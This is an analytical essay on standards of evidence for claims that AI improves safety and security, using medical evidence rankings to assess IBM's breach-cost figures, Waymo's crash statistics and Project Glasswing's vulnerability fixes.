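# Standards of evidence for claims that AI improves safety and security

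## What is claimed for AI in safety and security, and how medicine ranks evidence

Standards of evidence are a field's rules for what kind of study can support what kind of claim. Medicine began writing such rules down in the 1970s. Companies, AI laboratories and governments now say that artificial intelligence (AI) makes people and organisations safer. Their evidence ranges from a single customer's story to crash counts over hundreds of millions of miles. Medicine's rules, with some changes, are a good starting point for judging this evidence.

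### Three kinds of claim

In computer security, the claim is mostly about software for defenders that sorts alerts, spots intrusions or helps to contain them. It is usually used in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and responds to attacks in an organisation. IBM (2026) reported in its yearly study of breach costs that companies using AI and automation in security operations "cut breach costs" by almost $2 million on average. The average breach cost $4.99 million. A companion article from IBM gives the saving as $1.93 million and describes AI and automation as "delivering" it. IBM, which sells security software, sponsored and analysed the study, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted it. All 602 organisations in the sample had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, so the figure has no bearing on how often breaches happen.

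AI also controls machines that can injure people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company counts 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its benchmark of average human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over that mileage, the difference amounts to 841 fewer injury-causing crashes.

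A newer kind of claim concerns safeguards, the measures a developer builds into or around an AI model to prevent harmful output or action. In June 2026 the AI laboratory Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and is for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. The company says Fable 5's safeguards prevent it from offering attackers any such unique ability. At the launch, the company had also said that without safeguards people could misuse the model to cause "serious damage", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

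### What a causal claim says

All of these are causal claims, which compare what happened with what would have happened without the tool, everything else being the same. If IBM's wording is right, a breach that cost a firm using AI $4 million would have cost the same firm about $6 million without it.

Nobody ever observes the $6 million, because the firm went through the breach only once, with the tool running. In the usual notation, $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome for firm $i$ with the tool and $Y_i(0)$ is its outcome without it. The tool's effect on that firm is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, but one of the two outcomes is missing for every firm. Researchers therefore work with averages over groups and use other firms, or human drivers, as a substitute for the missing outcomes. This substitute is called the comparator, and how far to believe a study depends largely on how closely the comparator matches what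 would have happened in the missing case.

Safeguards are only a partial exception. A tester with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can give them the same request and compare the answers, which shows how the safeguards change the model's answers. It doesn't show whether they prevent attacks, because someone who gets a refusal may turn to another model, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone without safeguards. Refusals are a surrogate outcome, meaning something easier to count than the harm itself.

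### The statistical terms, with an example

Suppose that 1,000 firms choose to use an AI detection tool and 1,000 choose not to. A comparison of the two groups is an observational study. Over a year, 60 of the users and 90 of the non-users suffer a breach. The relative risk is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users, here 6% over 9%, or 0.67, which a seller would describe as a third fewer breaches.

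Chance alone will produce some gap between any two groups, and two statistics describe how much. The 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the range each time, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.91. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference. Here it is about 0.01, well below the 0.05 threshold that clinical researchers usually use for "statistical significance". With a tenth as many firms, and 6 breaches against 9, the relative risk would still be 0.67, but the p-value would rise to about 0.4 and the interval would stretch from 0.25 to 1.80, which is consistent with a large benefit, no effect or considerable harm.

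So far the tool looks good. Now divide the same 2,000 firms by whether they have a security team on duty round the clock:

| | Users of the tool | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a round-the-clock team | 30 breaches in 750 firms (4%) | 15 breaches in 375 firms (4%) |
| Firms without one | 30 breaches in 250 firms (12%) | 75 breaches in 625 firms (12%) |
| All firms | 60 breaches in 1,000 firms (6%) | 90 breaches in 1,000 firms (9%) |

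Within each kind of firm, users and non-users have exactly the same risk. The tool does nothing. Users did better because three quarters of them had a round-the-clock team, against three eighths of the non-users. This is confounding: a difference between users and non-users that affects the outcome and that a reader mistakes for an effect of the tool. (Where the difference is that well-run organisations both adopt more tools and suffer less anyway, the confounding is a healthy-adopter bias, a name adapted from the "healthy-user bias" of epidemiology.) With bars for averages, the arithmetic is

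$$\bar{Y}_{\text{users}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{non-users}} = \text{effect on users} + \left[\bar{Y}(0)_{\text{users}} - \bar{Y}(0)_{\text{non-users}}\right]$$

and the bracket holds the gap that would have existed if nobody had bought the tool. In the example the effect is zero and the bracket accounts for all three percentage points. The confidence interval and the p-value deal with chance and with nothing else, so a study ten times larger would only have narrowed the interval around the same wrong number.

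An analyst who had recorded staffing could compare firms with similar staffing and would find a relative risk of 1.0 in both kinds of firm. Waymo similarly adjusts its human benchmark for the types of road and the parts of each city where its cars drive. But analysts can adjust only for differences they have thought of and measured.

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tool. Of the 2,000 firms, 1,125 have a round-the-clock team. Tossing a coin for each firm would put about 562 of those 1,125 in each group, and each group would then have about 75 breaches. Because the toss doesn't depend on anything about the firm, it also tends to balance budgets, management and factors nobody recorded. Some imbalance remains by chance, and the confidence interval allows for it.

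### Medicine's ranking of study designs

Doctors began to think this way because they had been wrong, or at least unsupported, about treatments in daily use. In 1972 the Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane complained that many practices doctors considered effective lacked evidence from randomized trials. Gordon Guyatt first used the term "evidence-based medicine" in 1991, and in 1996 David Sackett and colleagues defined it as the "conscientious, explicit and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* recounts this history.

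By then, the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination had already published one of the first rankings of evidence, in 1979. Its three levels were good (randomized trials), fair (observational studies) and poor (expert opinion). Later rankings have more levels. The table lists the five that Iddagoda (2026) sets out for clinicians in *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* and gives an invented equivalent of each for an AI security tool.

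| Level | Study designs in medicine | Counterpart for an AI security tool |
|---|---|---|
| I | Systematic reviews and meta-analyses of randomized trials | A pooled analysis of several trials of alert-sorting tools |
| II | Randomized trials | A trial in which some SOC teams receive the tool by lot |
| III | Observational comparisons | Breach costs at firms that use the tool and firms that do not |
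| IV | Case reports and case series | A customer's account of an attack that the tool caught |
| V | Expert opinion, narrative reviews, laboratory research | A security chief's endorsement, or a detection score on test data |

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by a stated method, and a meta-analysis pools their numbers. Randomized trials rank high, just below these, because, in Iddagoda's account, random allocation reduces confounding and selection bias. Blinding, where neither patients nor investigators know who gets which treatment, reduces bias in how people behave and how they assess the result. A case report has no comparator, so a report that an AI tool caught an attack doesn't show whether the old software would have caught it too.

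The levels are coarse, so IBM's comparison and Waymo's both belong on level III even though they are not equally convincing. In the invented example, a threefold difference in risk between two kinds of firm was enough to produce a relative risk of 0.67. For confounding alone to explain Waymo's result, the hidden difference would have to change crash rates more than fivefold. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004) called medicine's 1979 scheme "too simple" because it did not settle whether a small, badly designed trial should still count as good evidence, or whether an observational study should stay at the middle level however convincing it was. They went on to develop GRADE, a method for rating a whole body of evidence.

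They also argued that systematic reviews should not be a level at all. A well-conducted review can find excellent trials, poor studies that contradict one another, or nothing. Iddagoda's top level partly avoids this objection by admitting only reviews of randomized trials, but a review of bad trials would still rank highest. A buyer therefore learns little from the words "systematic review" on a vendor's page without knowing what studies the reviewers found.

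### The hormone therapy reversal

The case of hormone replacement therapy, which relieves the symptoms of menopause, did most to make doctors wary of level III evidence. Prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because the drugs also seemed to protect the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives the figures. A 1998 meta-analysis of many observational studies found roughly 30% less coronary heart disease among women taking hormones, with narrow confidence intervals. The relative risk was 0.70 among women taking oestrogen alone (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75) and 0.66 among those taking oestrogen with progestin (0.53 to 0.84).

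The Women's Health Initiative then tested the drugs in two randomised trials. According to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*, the investigators assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to the combined therapy or a placebo, and 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy to oestrogen alone or a placebo. The results are given as hazard ratios, which read like relative risks but take account of when events occur. Women on the combined therapy had more heart disease, with a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), and more strokes, at 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85). *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that oestrogen alone made no clear difference to heart disease, at 0.94 (0.78 to 1.14), but raised the risk of stroke, at 1.35 (1.07 to 1.70). Both trials ended early, the combined-therapy trial because of breast cancer and the oestrogen-alone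 trial because of strokes and the lack of benefit to the heart.

The observational interval for heart disease does not overlap with the trial's for either treatment. The earlier studies had almost ruled out chance as an explanation for their results, but the problem was something other than chance.

The reason the trial disagreed with the earlier studies is less settled than textbooks suggest. One possible explanation is confounding. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, which pooled 10 randomized trials with 38,908 participants and found no effect on coronary events, could not rule out that the earlier association reflected diet or lifestyle. Another is that the trial studied different women. Most participants started treatment long after menopause, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports later analyses suggesting that women closer to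 menopause may have a different risk profile, an idea known as the timing hypothesis. The same review notes that the absolute risks were small and that the therapy had no effect on deaths from all causes. A randomized trial provides trustworthy evidence about its participants, but applying the result to other people requires further argument.

Observational studies don't usually mislead this badly. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* cites systematic reviews that found generally good agreement between randomized and observational studies. The effect sizes agreed less well. In 62% of comparisons on the same topic, the odds ratios (a measure similar to relative risk) differed by more than half. A firm weighing the price of a security product against a saving of $1.93 million per breach needs the size of the effect to be right as well as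 its direction.

### A ranking for enterprise security

Security researchers have borrowed from medicine and added rankings of their own. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reviewed 151 works and sorted their methods into eleven families. For studies in which researchers build something, such as a risk framework or a training platform, and then evaluate it, Le ranks five designs from weakest to strongest:

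1. an illustrative scenario, where the authors apply their product to a made-up case;
2. expert evaluation, where practitioners give an opinion of it;
3. application in a real organisation;
4. comparison with an existing product on a shared task;
5. an experiment that randomizes participants or systems to the new product or a baseline.

Le judges that a claim that something works in operation needs evidence at step 4 or 5, and finds that most of the reviewed work is at steps 2 and 3. In one typical project, ten professionals at three financial institutions gave rounds of feedback on a decision aid for people who manage threats and incidents. The feedback improved the aid and suggested that it might be useful, but no separate test followed. Le gives no tally by step, so the finding about steps 2 and 3 is a reading of the literature rather than a count. It also rests on a selection of 151 works,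 which a single coder assigned to steps. The finding is still consistent with the rest of the review.

The order differs from medicine's in a way that matters for AI products. A comparison of two detectors on test data can reach step 4, above use in a real organisation, whereas medicine would place it at the bottom, with laboratory research. Le's own material gives reason to prefer medicine's order. In one careful study of intrusion detection, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, reached 99.9% accuracy, ahead of two kinds of neural network at 98%. In two other studies, neural networks came first. Le attributes the disagreement to the datasets, data preparation and other design choices, and concludes that a detector's headline accuracy on a benchmark is not a stable estimate of its performance in an enterprise.

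Le also describes the kind of claim each family of methods can support. A survey supports "in this sampled population, X was associated with Y", and IBM's data would support such a claim about AI and breach costs. According to Le, only a randomized field experiment supports a causal claim about what people do. Such experiments are rare in security, but Glas and colleagues randomized 144 students to an existing training exercise for SOC analysts or a redesigned one, and found that the redesign shortened training with no loss of knowledge. Lee and colleagues ran phishing training as a game during employees' normal work, and employees randomly assigned to it became better at spotting and avoiding phishing than the control group. Neither trial tested an AI tool.

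## Stating the claim and choosing the outcome

No study can test the claim "AI cuts breaches", because it does not specify whose breaches, which AI, or what the comparison is. Clinical researchers avoid this problem by specifying four parts of a question: the population, the intervention, the comparator and the outcome. Many also add the time period. For an AI tool, the intervention has to specify the model version, since a vendor can replace the model behind a product several times a year and results for one model may not hold for the next.

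In May 2026 Anthropic published early results from Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that the software company Oracle was finding and fixing flaws "multiple times faster than before". The table gives rewritten versions of the slogan and the Oracle claim, with invented details where the originals give none.

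| Part | "AI cuts breaches" | Oracle's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Hospitals with more than 200 beds | Oracle teams that maintain supported products and cloud services |
| Tool and version | Version 4 of a named detector, added to existing monitoring | Claude Mythos Preview, added to existing scanners |
| Comparator | Similar hospitals with existing monitoring only | Similar Oracle teams with existing scanners only, in the same months |
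| Outcome | Breaches of patient records reported to the regulator | Median days from finding a flaw to releasing a fix, for flaws that Oracle's engineers rate high or critical |
| Period | 24 months from installation | Six months from a date set in advance |

"Faster" could mean more fixes per month or fewer days per fix, and one can improve while the other gets worse. A team that suddenly finds five times as many flaws may release more fixes every month while each flaw waits longer to be fixed. "Than before" compares Oracle with itself at an earlier date, when its staff, code and workload were also different. A testable claim also needs to specify the size of the improvement. "Multiple times" suggests at least twice as fast, so a fall in the median time to fix from 30 days to 25 would count against the claim.

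### Outcomes by distance from harm

Even the rewritten Oracle claim is only about fixes, whereas customers want fewer breaches and smaller losses. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, a think-tank report on American cybersecurity policy, separates the attributes of computer systems from outcomes. Attributes include the number of known flaws and the share of firms that follow a given practice. Harmful outcomes include stolen money, injuries, downtime and compromised information. Most available statistics describe attributes. The table below orders measures from those closest to the tool to those closest to the harm.

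| Measure | What else must be true for it to reduce harm | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accuracy | The detector works on live traffic, where attacks are rare | Vendors and academic testers |
| Alerts handled | The real attacks are among the alerts that analysts act on | Each SOC and its suppliers |
| Time to resolve | Closing a case sooner stops an attack sooner | Each SOC and its suppliers |
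| Flaws found | The flaws are real and somebody fixes them | Developers and public registers |
| Flaws fixed | Users install the fix, and attackers would otherwise have used the flaw | Developers, partly in public |
| Breaches | The breaches avoided are ones that do damage | Victims, insurers and regulators |
| Losses | Nothing further | Victims and insurers, with some complaints to police |

Sellers tend to have data from the top of the table. Microsoft's studies of its own customers, for example, measure time to resolve.

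Public data are richest in the middle. The CVE programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, and the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports a rival count of 97,664 the next morning and a total of 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes the increase mainly to AI-assisted searching. But a rising count is hard to interpret. The Atlantic Council points out that, for a policymaker, it combines the effects of bad software design and success at finding flaws. Anthropic's update also reports that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

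Attacks have not risen as fast as discoveries. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an analysis by Cisco's threat researchers in which published flaws rose 105% in a year and additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37%. Microsoft's September release covered 975 flaws, and attackers had already exploited three of them. Counts of exploited flaws also differ by source. For January to August 2026, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges several catalogues, shows 674 newly listed flaws. Google's threat researchers found 141 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), but they counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in those months.

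Official statistics on breaches and losses are much thinner. The Atlantic Council names three American sources:

- The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from victims.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose incidents that are material, meaning important to investors.
- The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents. It still awaited implementation when the Atlantic Council wrote.

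There is little agreement about what to measure in cybersecurity. When government auditors criticised the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy for lacking outcome measures, the White House cyber office answered that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". The auditors had suggested counting incident reports. The Atlantic Council replies that a count of reports is still an attribute rather than an outcome. It recommends that reports include consistent, updated estimates of the damage and that one federal body publish the totals.

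Better reports of this kind would still cover only organisations that had incidents, as IBM's sample does, so nobody evaluating a tool could calculate a relative risk from them. Insurers know which policyholders claimed and which didn't, and a claim normally means a real loss. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, found 18 studies that related security measures to incidents or losses in real organisations. Eleven came from industry, several of them from insurers and brokers. However, insurers' data cover only insured firms and may miss incidents that an insurer settled without a formal claim.

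### What a 99% detector delivers

Suppose a detector flags 99% of malicious events (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and that one event in 10,000 is malicious. Out of a million events, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Analysts therefore receive 10,098 alerts, of which 99, or slightly under 1%, are real.

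With sensitivity $s$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $p$ of events that are malicious (the base rate), the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because only 100 of the 10,099 alerts would then be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000. Overall accuracy does not indicate what share of alerts are real. The detector classifies 99% of events correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly. So the 99.9% accuracy that Le cites for one intrusion detector means little unless a buyer also knows how common attacks were in the test data and are on the buyer's own network.

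Many AI products now sort the alerts from such a detector. Suppose one keeps 95% of the real alerts and discards 95% of the false ones. Analysts then see about 594 alerts, of which 94 are real. The vendor can truthfully advertise 94% fewer alerts, and about one alert in six is real instead of one in a hundred. But the number of attacks that never reach an analyst rises from one in every 100 to six.

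The sorting tool reduces the number of alerts by the same amount whether or not it makes the organisation safer. Its effect on safety depends on what the analysts did before. If they were so tired of false alarms that they overlooked half the real attacks among 10,000 alerts, they will probably catch more attacks with the tool. If they checked every alert properly, they will miss five more attacks with the tool than they did without it.

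### When a surrogate is valid

Medicine has a much worse example of a surrogate that improved while the outcome did not. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide, or a placebo.

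Echt and colleagues reported the result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.4. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also trigger other, fatal rhythms. A doctor who checked only the extra beats would have thought the treatment was working.

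A simple equation shows what went wrong:

$$\Delta H = \beta\,\Delta S + \delta$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the change that a treatment or tool makes in the surrogate, $\beta$ is the change in harm that follows from each unit of that change, and $\delta$ is the change in harm that the treatment or tool causes in other ways. Patients with more extra beats died more often, which suggested a value for $\beta$, though this association could have been confounded, with damaged hearts causing both the beats and the deaths. It gave no information about $\delta$, which in CAST was large and harmful.

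In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test of a surrogate. Once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. In the equation, $\delta$ has to be zero. A more practical check uses several randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the harm, and asks whether the treatments that changed the surrogate more also reduced the harm more. A surrogate can pass for one class of drug and fail for another, because a different drug has a different $\delta$. Security has too few randomized trials for this check, so whoever offers a surrogate as evidence has to argue for both $\beta$ and $\delta$. (Clean test results for an AI model are surrogates too, and need the same argument.)

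Multi-factor authentication, which asks a user for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, shows why the argument matters. Woods and Seymour cite a Microsoft study in which it cut the risk of account takeover by 99%. They also cite the insurance broker Marsh, which compared eleven security measures across organisations and found that multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may apply it unevenly, leaving some accounts open, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. Marsh also tested each measure separately, which can give spurious results. Neither study was a randomized trial, so the contrast doesn't prove that the measure fails organisations, but it does mean a buyer can't assume that a 99% lower risk of account takeover will reduce losses by anything close to 99%.

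### What Project Glasswing's fixes are worth

Project Glasswing has unusually good public data on flaws found and fixed, and their effect on harm can at least be estimated. Since the project began in April 2026, its partners have searched their own software, while Anthropic has searched open-source software and reported flaws to the maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw in its own product, the fix doesn't appear in Anthropic's record.

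It is also unclear how much Mythos Preview adds to older tools. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. That percentage covers only a sixth of the candidates and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

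VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, from a list on the same dashboard that shows each flaw's status. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that 4,866 more had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed. It calls these "almost 13%" of the relevant flaws, but that is their share of all 37,966 candidates. They are 92% of the 5,276 entries on the list that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn.

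The counts of 217 and 629 differ because they use different definitions. According to Cornelißen, the larger number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The definition also affects the trend. VulnCheck describes a project that has stalled, with 202 fixes in early September and 217 in November. By the wider definition, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 fixes in late May, and the count rose to 421 in early September and 629 in November. VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the subject, but both numbers are on Anthropic's own site. For judging the project's effect, 629 seems the better count, since a released patch protects users even if the maintainers never replied to the report.

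Some of those fixes would have happened anyway. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck described an earlier case in which another company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

How many attacks did the fixes prevent? Attackers never use most flaws. If they use about 1.4% of them, VulnCheck's figure for the first half of 2026, then 217 fixes removed

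$$217 \times 0.014 \approx 3$$

flaws that attackers would have exploited. The calculation assumes that the flaws an AI model finds are typical of all flaws, and that 1.4% is the chance that a typical flaw is ever exploited.

The second assumption is the weaker one. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in those six months by the number published in the same period. These are largely different flaws, and 148 of the 495 newly exploited ones had been public for more than a year. The ratio also falls whenever publication speeds up, and it was 2.7% in late 2023. Zero Day Clock does not divide the two counts, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the count of published flaws but not the count of exploited ones. Woods and Seymour cite an older estimate that attackers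 eventually exploit around 5% of flaws. The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

| Share of flaws that attackers exploit | Of 217 fixes | Of 629 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% (2 of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic) | 1 | 3 |
| 1.4% (VulnCheck's ratio for early 2026) | 3 | 9 |
| 5% (older lifetime estimate) | 11 | 31 |

Some direct evidence suggests that AI-found flaws are exploited about as often as other flaws. VulnCheck checked 1,061 AI-found flaws against its list of exploited flaws and found 14 on it, or 1.3%, close to its ratio for all flaws. But most of these discoveries are recent, and evidence of exploitation often takes months or years to appear.

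These flaws may also be worse than typical, which would make each fix more valuable. Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look critical or severe, and it searches software that much of the internet depends on. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Claude model found 22 flaws in two weeks in an earlier project on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity.

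Other evidence suggests that the flaws Claude finds matter less. Among findings that had both ratings in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Attackers also often exploit other kinds of flaws. A third of those newly exploited in early 2026 were in systems for managing websites, such as WordPress plugins, whereas the flaws that Anthropic has published are mostly memory errors in other kinds of software.

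The low exploitation rate of 2 in 442 is weak evidence for this view. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.6%, which includes 1.4%. The value of a fix also depends on the chance that attackers would have used the flaw if Glasswing had not found it, and more data of this kind would not measure that chance. Glasswing found all 442 flaws, and for many of them a patch was available before attackers learned of the flaw, so the low rate could mean that the flaws were harmless or that the fixes worked.

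Three is a reasonable order-of-magnitude guess, and anything from one to about thirty is defensible. For scale, VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in half a year. None of these numbers is a count of breaches. One exploited flaw may affect a single company or thousands. Anthropic also notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

Publishing a flaw can itself also cause harm, which is the $\delta$ in the equation. In early 2026 an AI agent from another company, Hacktron AI, found a flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product. Greig reports that Google saw attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups doing so within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and work out the flaws behind them. An organisation that was slow to install the fix may have been worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

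## Comparing organisations that adopt AI with those that do not

Most of the evidence that AI helps defenders comes from comparing organisations that chose to use it with those that did not. IBM's figure of $1.93 million saved per breach is a widely repeated example, and many similar comparisons share its weaknesses.

### How IBM calculates the saving

The saving is the difference between two averages, both given in ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis from a news site about data and law. The 36% of organisations that reported extensive use of AI and automation in security had an average breach cost of $4 million and took 215 days to find and contain the breach. Those that reported no use averaged $5.93 million and 280 days. About a quarter of the sample reported no use, which leaves roughly two fifths that made limited use of AI and are not counted in the saving.

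The costs are estimates from interviews, of which there were 3,558 in 2026. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, describes how researchers add up the costs of detecting a breach, notifying people, helping victims afterwards and losing business. Interviewees mark amounts on a number line instead of giving exact figures, and the researchers extrapolate the value of lost customers. The 2025 edition excluded breaches of fewer than 2,960 records or more than 113,620.

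In that edition, the researchers acknowledge that they did not draw a scientific sample, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the results. They believe their sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. They also left organisational characteristics out of the analysis, so they cannot determine how far these might explain the results. ComplexDiscovery found most of the same limits in the 2026 edition and noted that the study does not control for the maturity of security programmes.

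IBM describes the result much more confidently elsewhere. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) presents the $1.93 million as "cost savings" from extensive use. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an IBM article for executives, calls AI "a core control mechanism" for limiting financial exposure. The 2025 edition of the report called the link between AI and cost a "correlation", but on the same pages it credited AI with driving costs down.

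IBM attributes the saving to speed, writing in 2025 that finding and containing breaches faster "directly equated to cost savings". But between the two editions, the difference in how long extensive users and non-users took to do this shrank from 80 days to 65, while the difference in cost grew slightly, from $1.90 million to $1.93 million. Each year's sample is new, so this is only weak evidence against IBM's explanation.

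The trend in average breach costs is no better as evidence. In ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an interviewee credited AI with much of the fall in 2025. A year later, the share of sampled organisations using AI extensively had risen from 32% to 36%, but the average cost reached a record high.

The size of the saving also depends on which comparison a reader picks. The 2025 edition contains at least four:

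| Comparison in the 2025 edition | Difference in average breach cost |
|---|---|
| Extensive use of security AI and automation, against none | $1.90 million lower |
| High use of AI-driven insights, against low or no use | $1.05 million lower |
| AI-driven insights, against the overall average | $223,503 lower |
| "Adoption of AI tools", against the overall average | $193,511 higher |

These figures are compatible. Leaving out the limited users widens the difference, and comparing users with an average that includes those same users narrows it. The last row probably concerns AI tools across the business, which can introduce their own risks. A buyer who has seen only the first row might still be surprised by the others.

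### Why breached firms cannot show prevention

A firm whose AI tool stopped every attack could not appear in IBM's sample. Preventing breaches can even make AI users look worse. Suppose a group of firms would have had ten breaches in a year, five costing $2 million each and five costing $8 million each, for an average of $5 million. A tool that prevents the five cheaper breaches saves the group $10 million but raises the average cost of the remaining breaches to $8 million.

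The lack of a breach rate also matters for budgeting, because a firm receives the saving only if it has a breach. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article for security professionals, suggests setting the saving of nearly $2 million against the cost of tools and staff. For a firm with a one-in-twenty chance of a breach of this size each year, however, even a genuine saving of $1.93 million is worth an average of $96,500 a year.

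### The healthy-adopter bias

Suppose a study avoids this problem by following 1,000 firms for a year, whether or not they suffer a breach. Of these, 400 are well run and have a 2% risk of a breach, and the other 600 have a 6% risk. An AI tool that does nothing comes on the market. Well-run firms are keener on new security products, so 70% of them adopt it, compared with 20% of the rest.

| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
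|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms (2% risk) | 280 firms, 5.6 expected breaches | 120 firms, 2.4 expected breaches |
| Other firms (6% risk) | 120 firms, 7.2 expected breaches | 480 firms, 28.8 expected breaches |
| All firms | 12.8 in 400 firms (3.2%) | 31.2 in 600 firms (5.2%) |

The relative risk is 3.2% over 5.2%, or 0.62, and the vendor can report 38% fewer breaches among its customers.

The bias persists as a tool becomes common. If adoption rises to 95% of the well-run firms and 60% of the others, the apparent reduction is still 31%, because the few firms left without the tool are almost all badly run. In IBM's samples, the share of organisations using no security AI fell from 33% in 2024 to 28% in 2025 and about 25% in 2026, so the non-users may be an increasingly unusual group.

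Asking firms how well they manage security helps less than one might expect. Suppose a questionnaire correctly sorts 80% of firms into well run and badly run. An analyst who compares only firms with the same result will still find an apparent reduction of about 29%, because each group contains both kinds of firm.

Differences in staffing might explain part of IBM's result. In the 2025 edition, organisations with a severe shortage of security skills had an average breach cost of $5.22 million, compared with $3.65 million for those with little or no shortage. If shortages were 30 percentage points more common among non-users of AI than among extensive users, they would account for about $0.5 million of the $1.90 million gap between the two groups. Even if every non-user had a shortage and no extensive user did, staffing would explain only $1.57 million of the gap.

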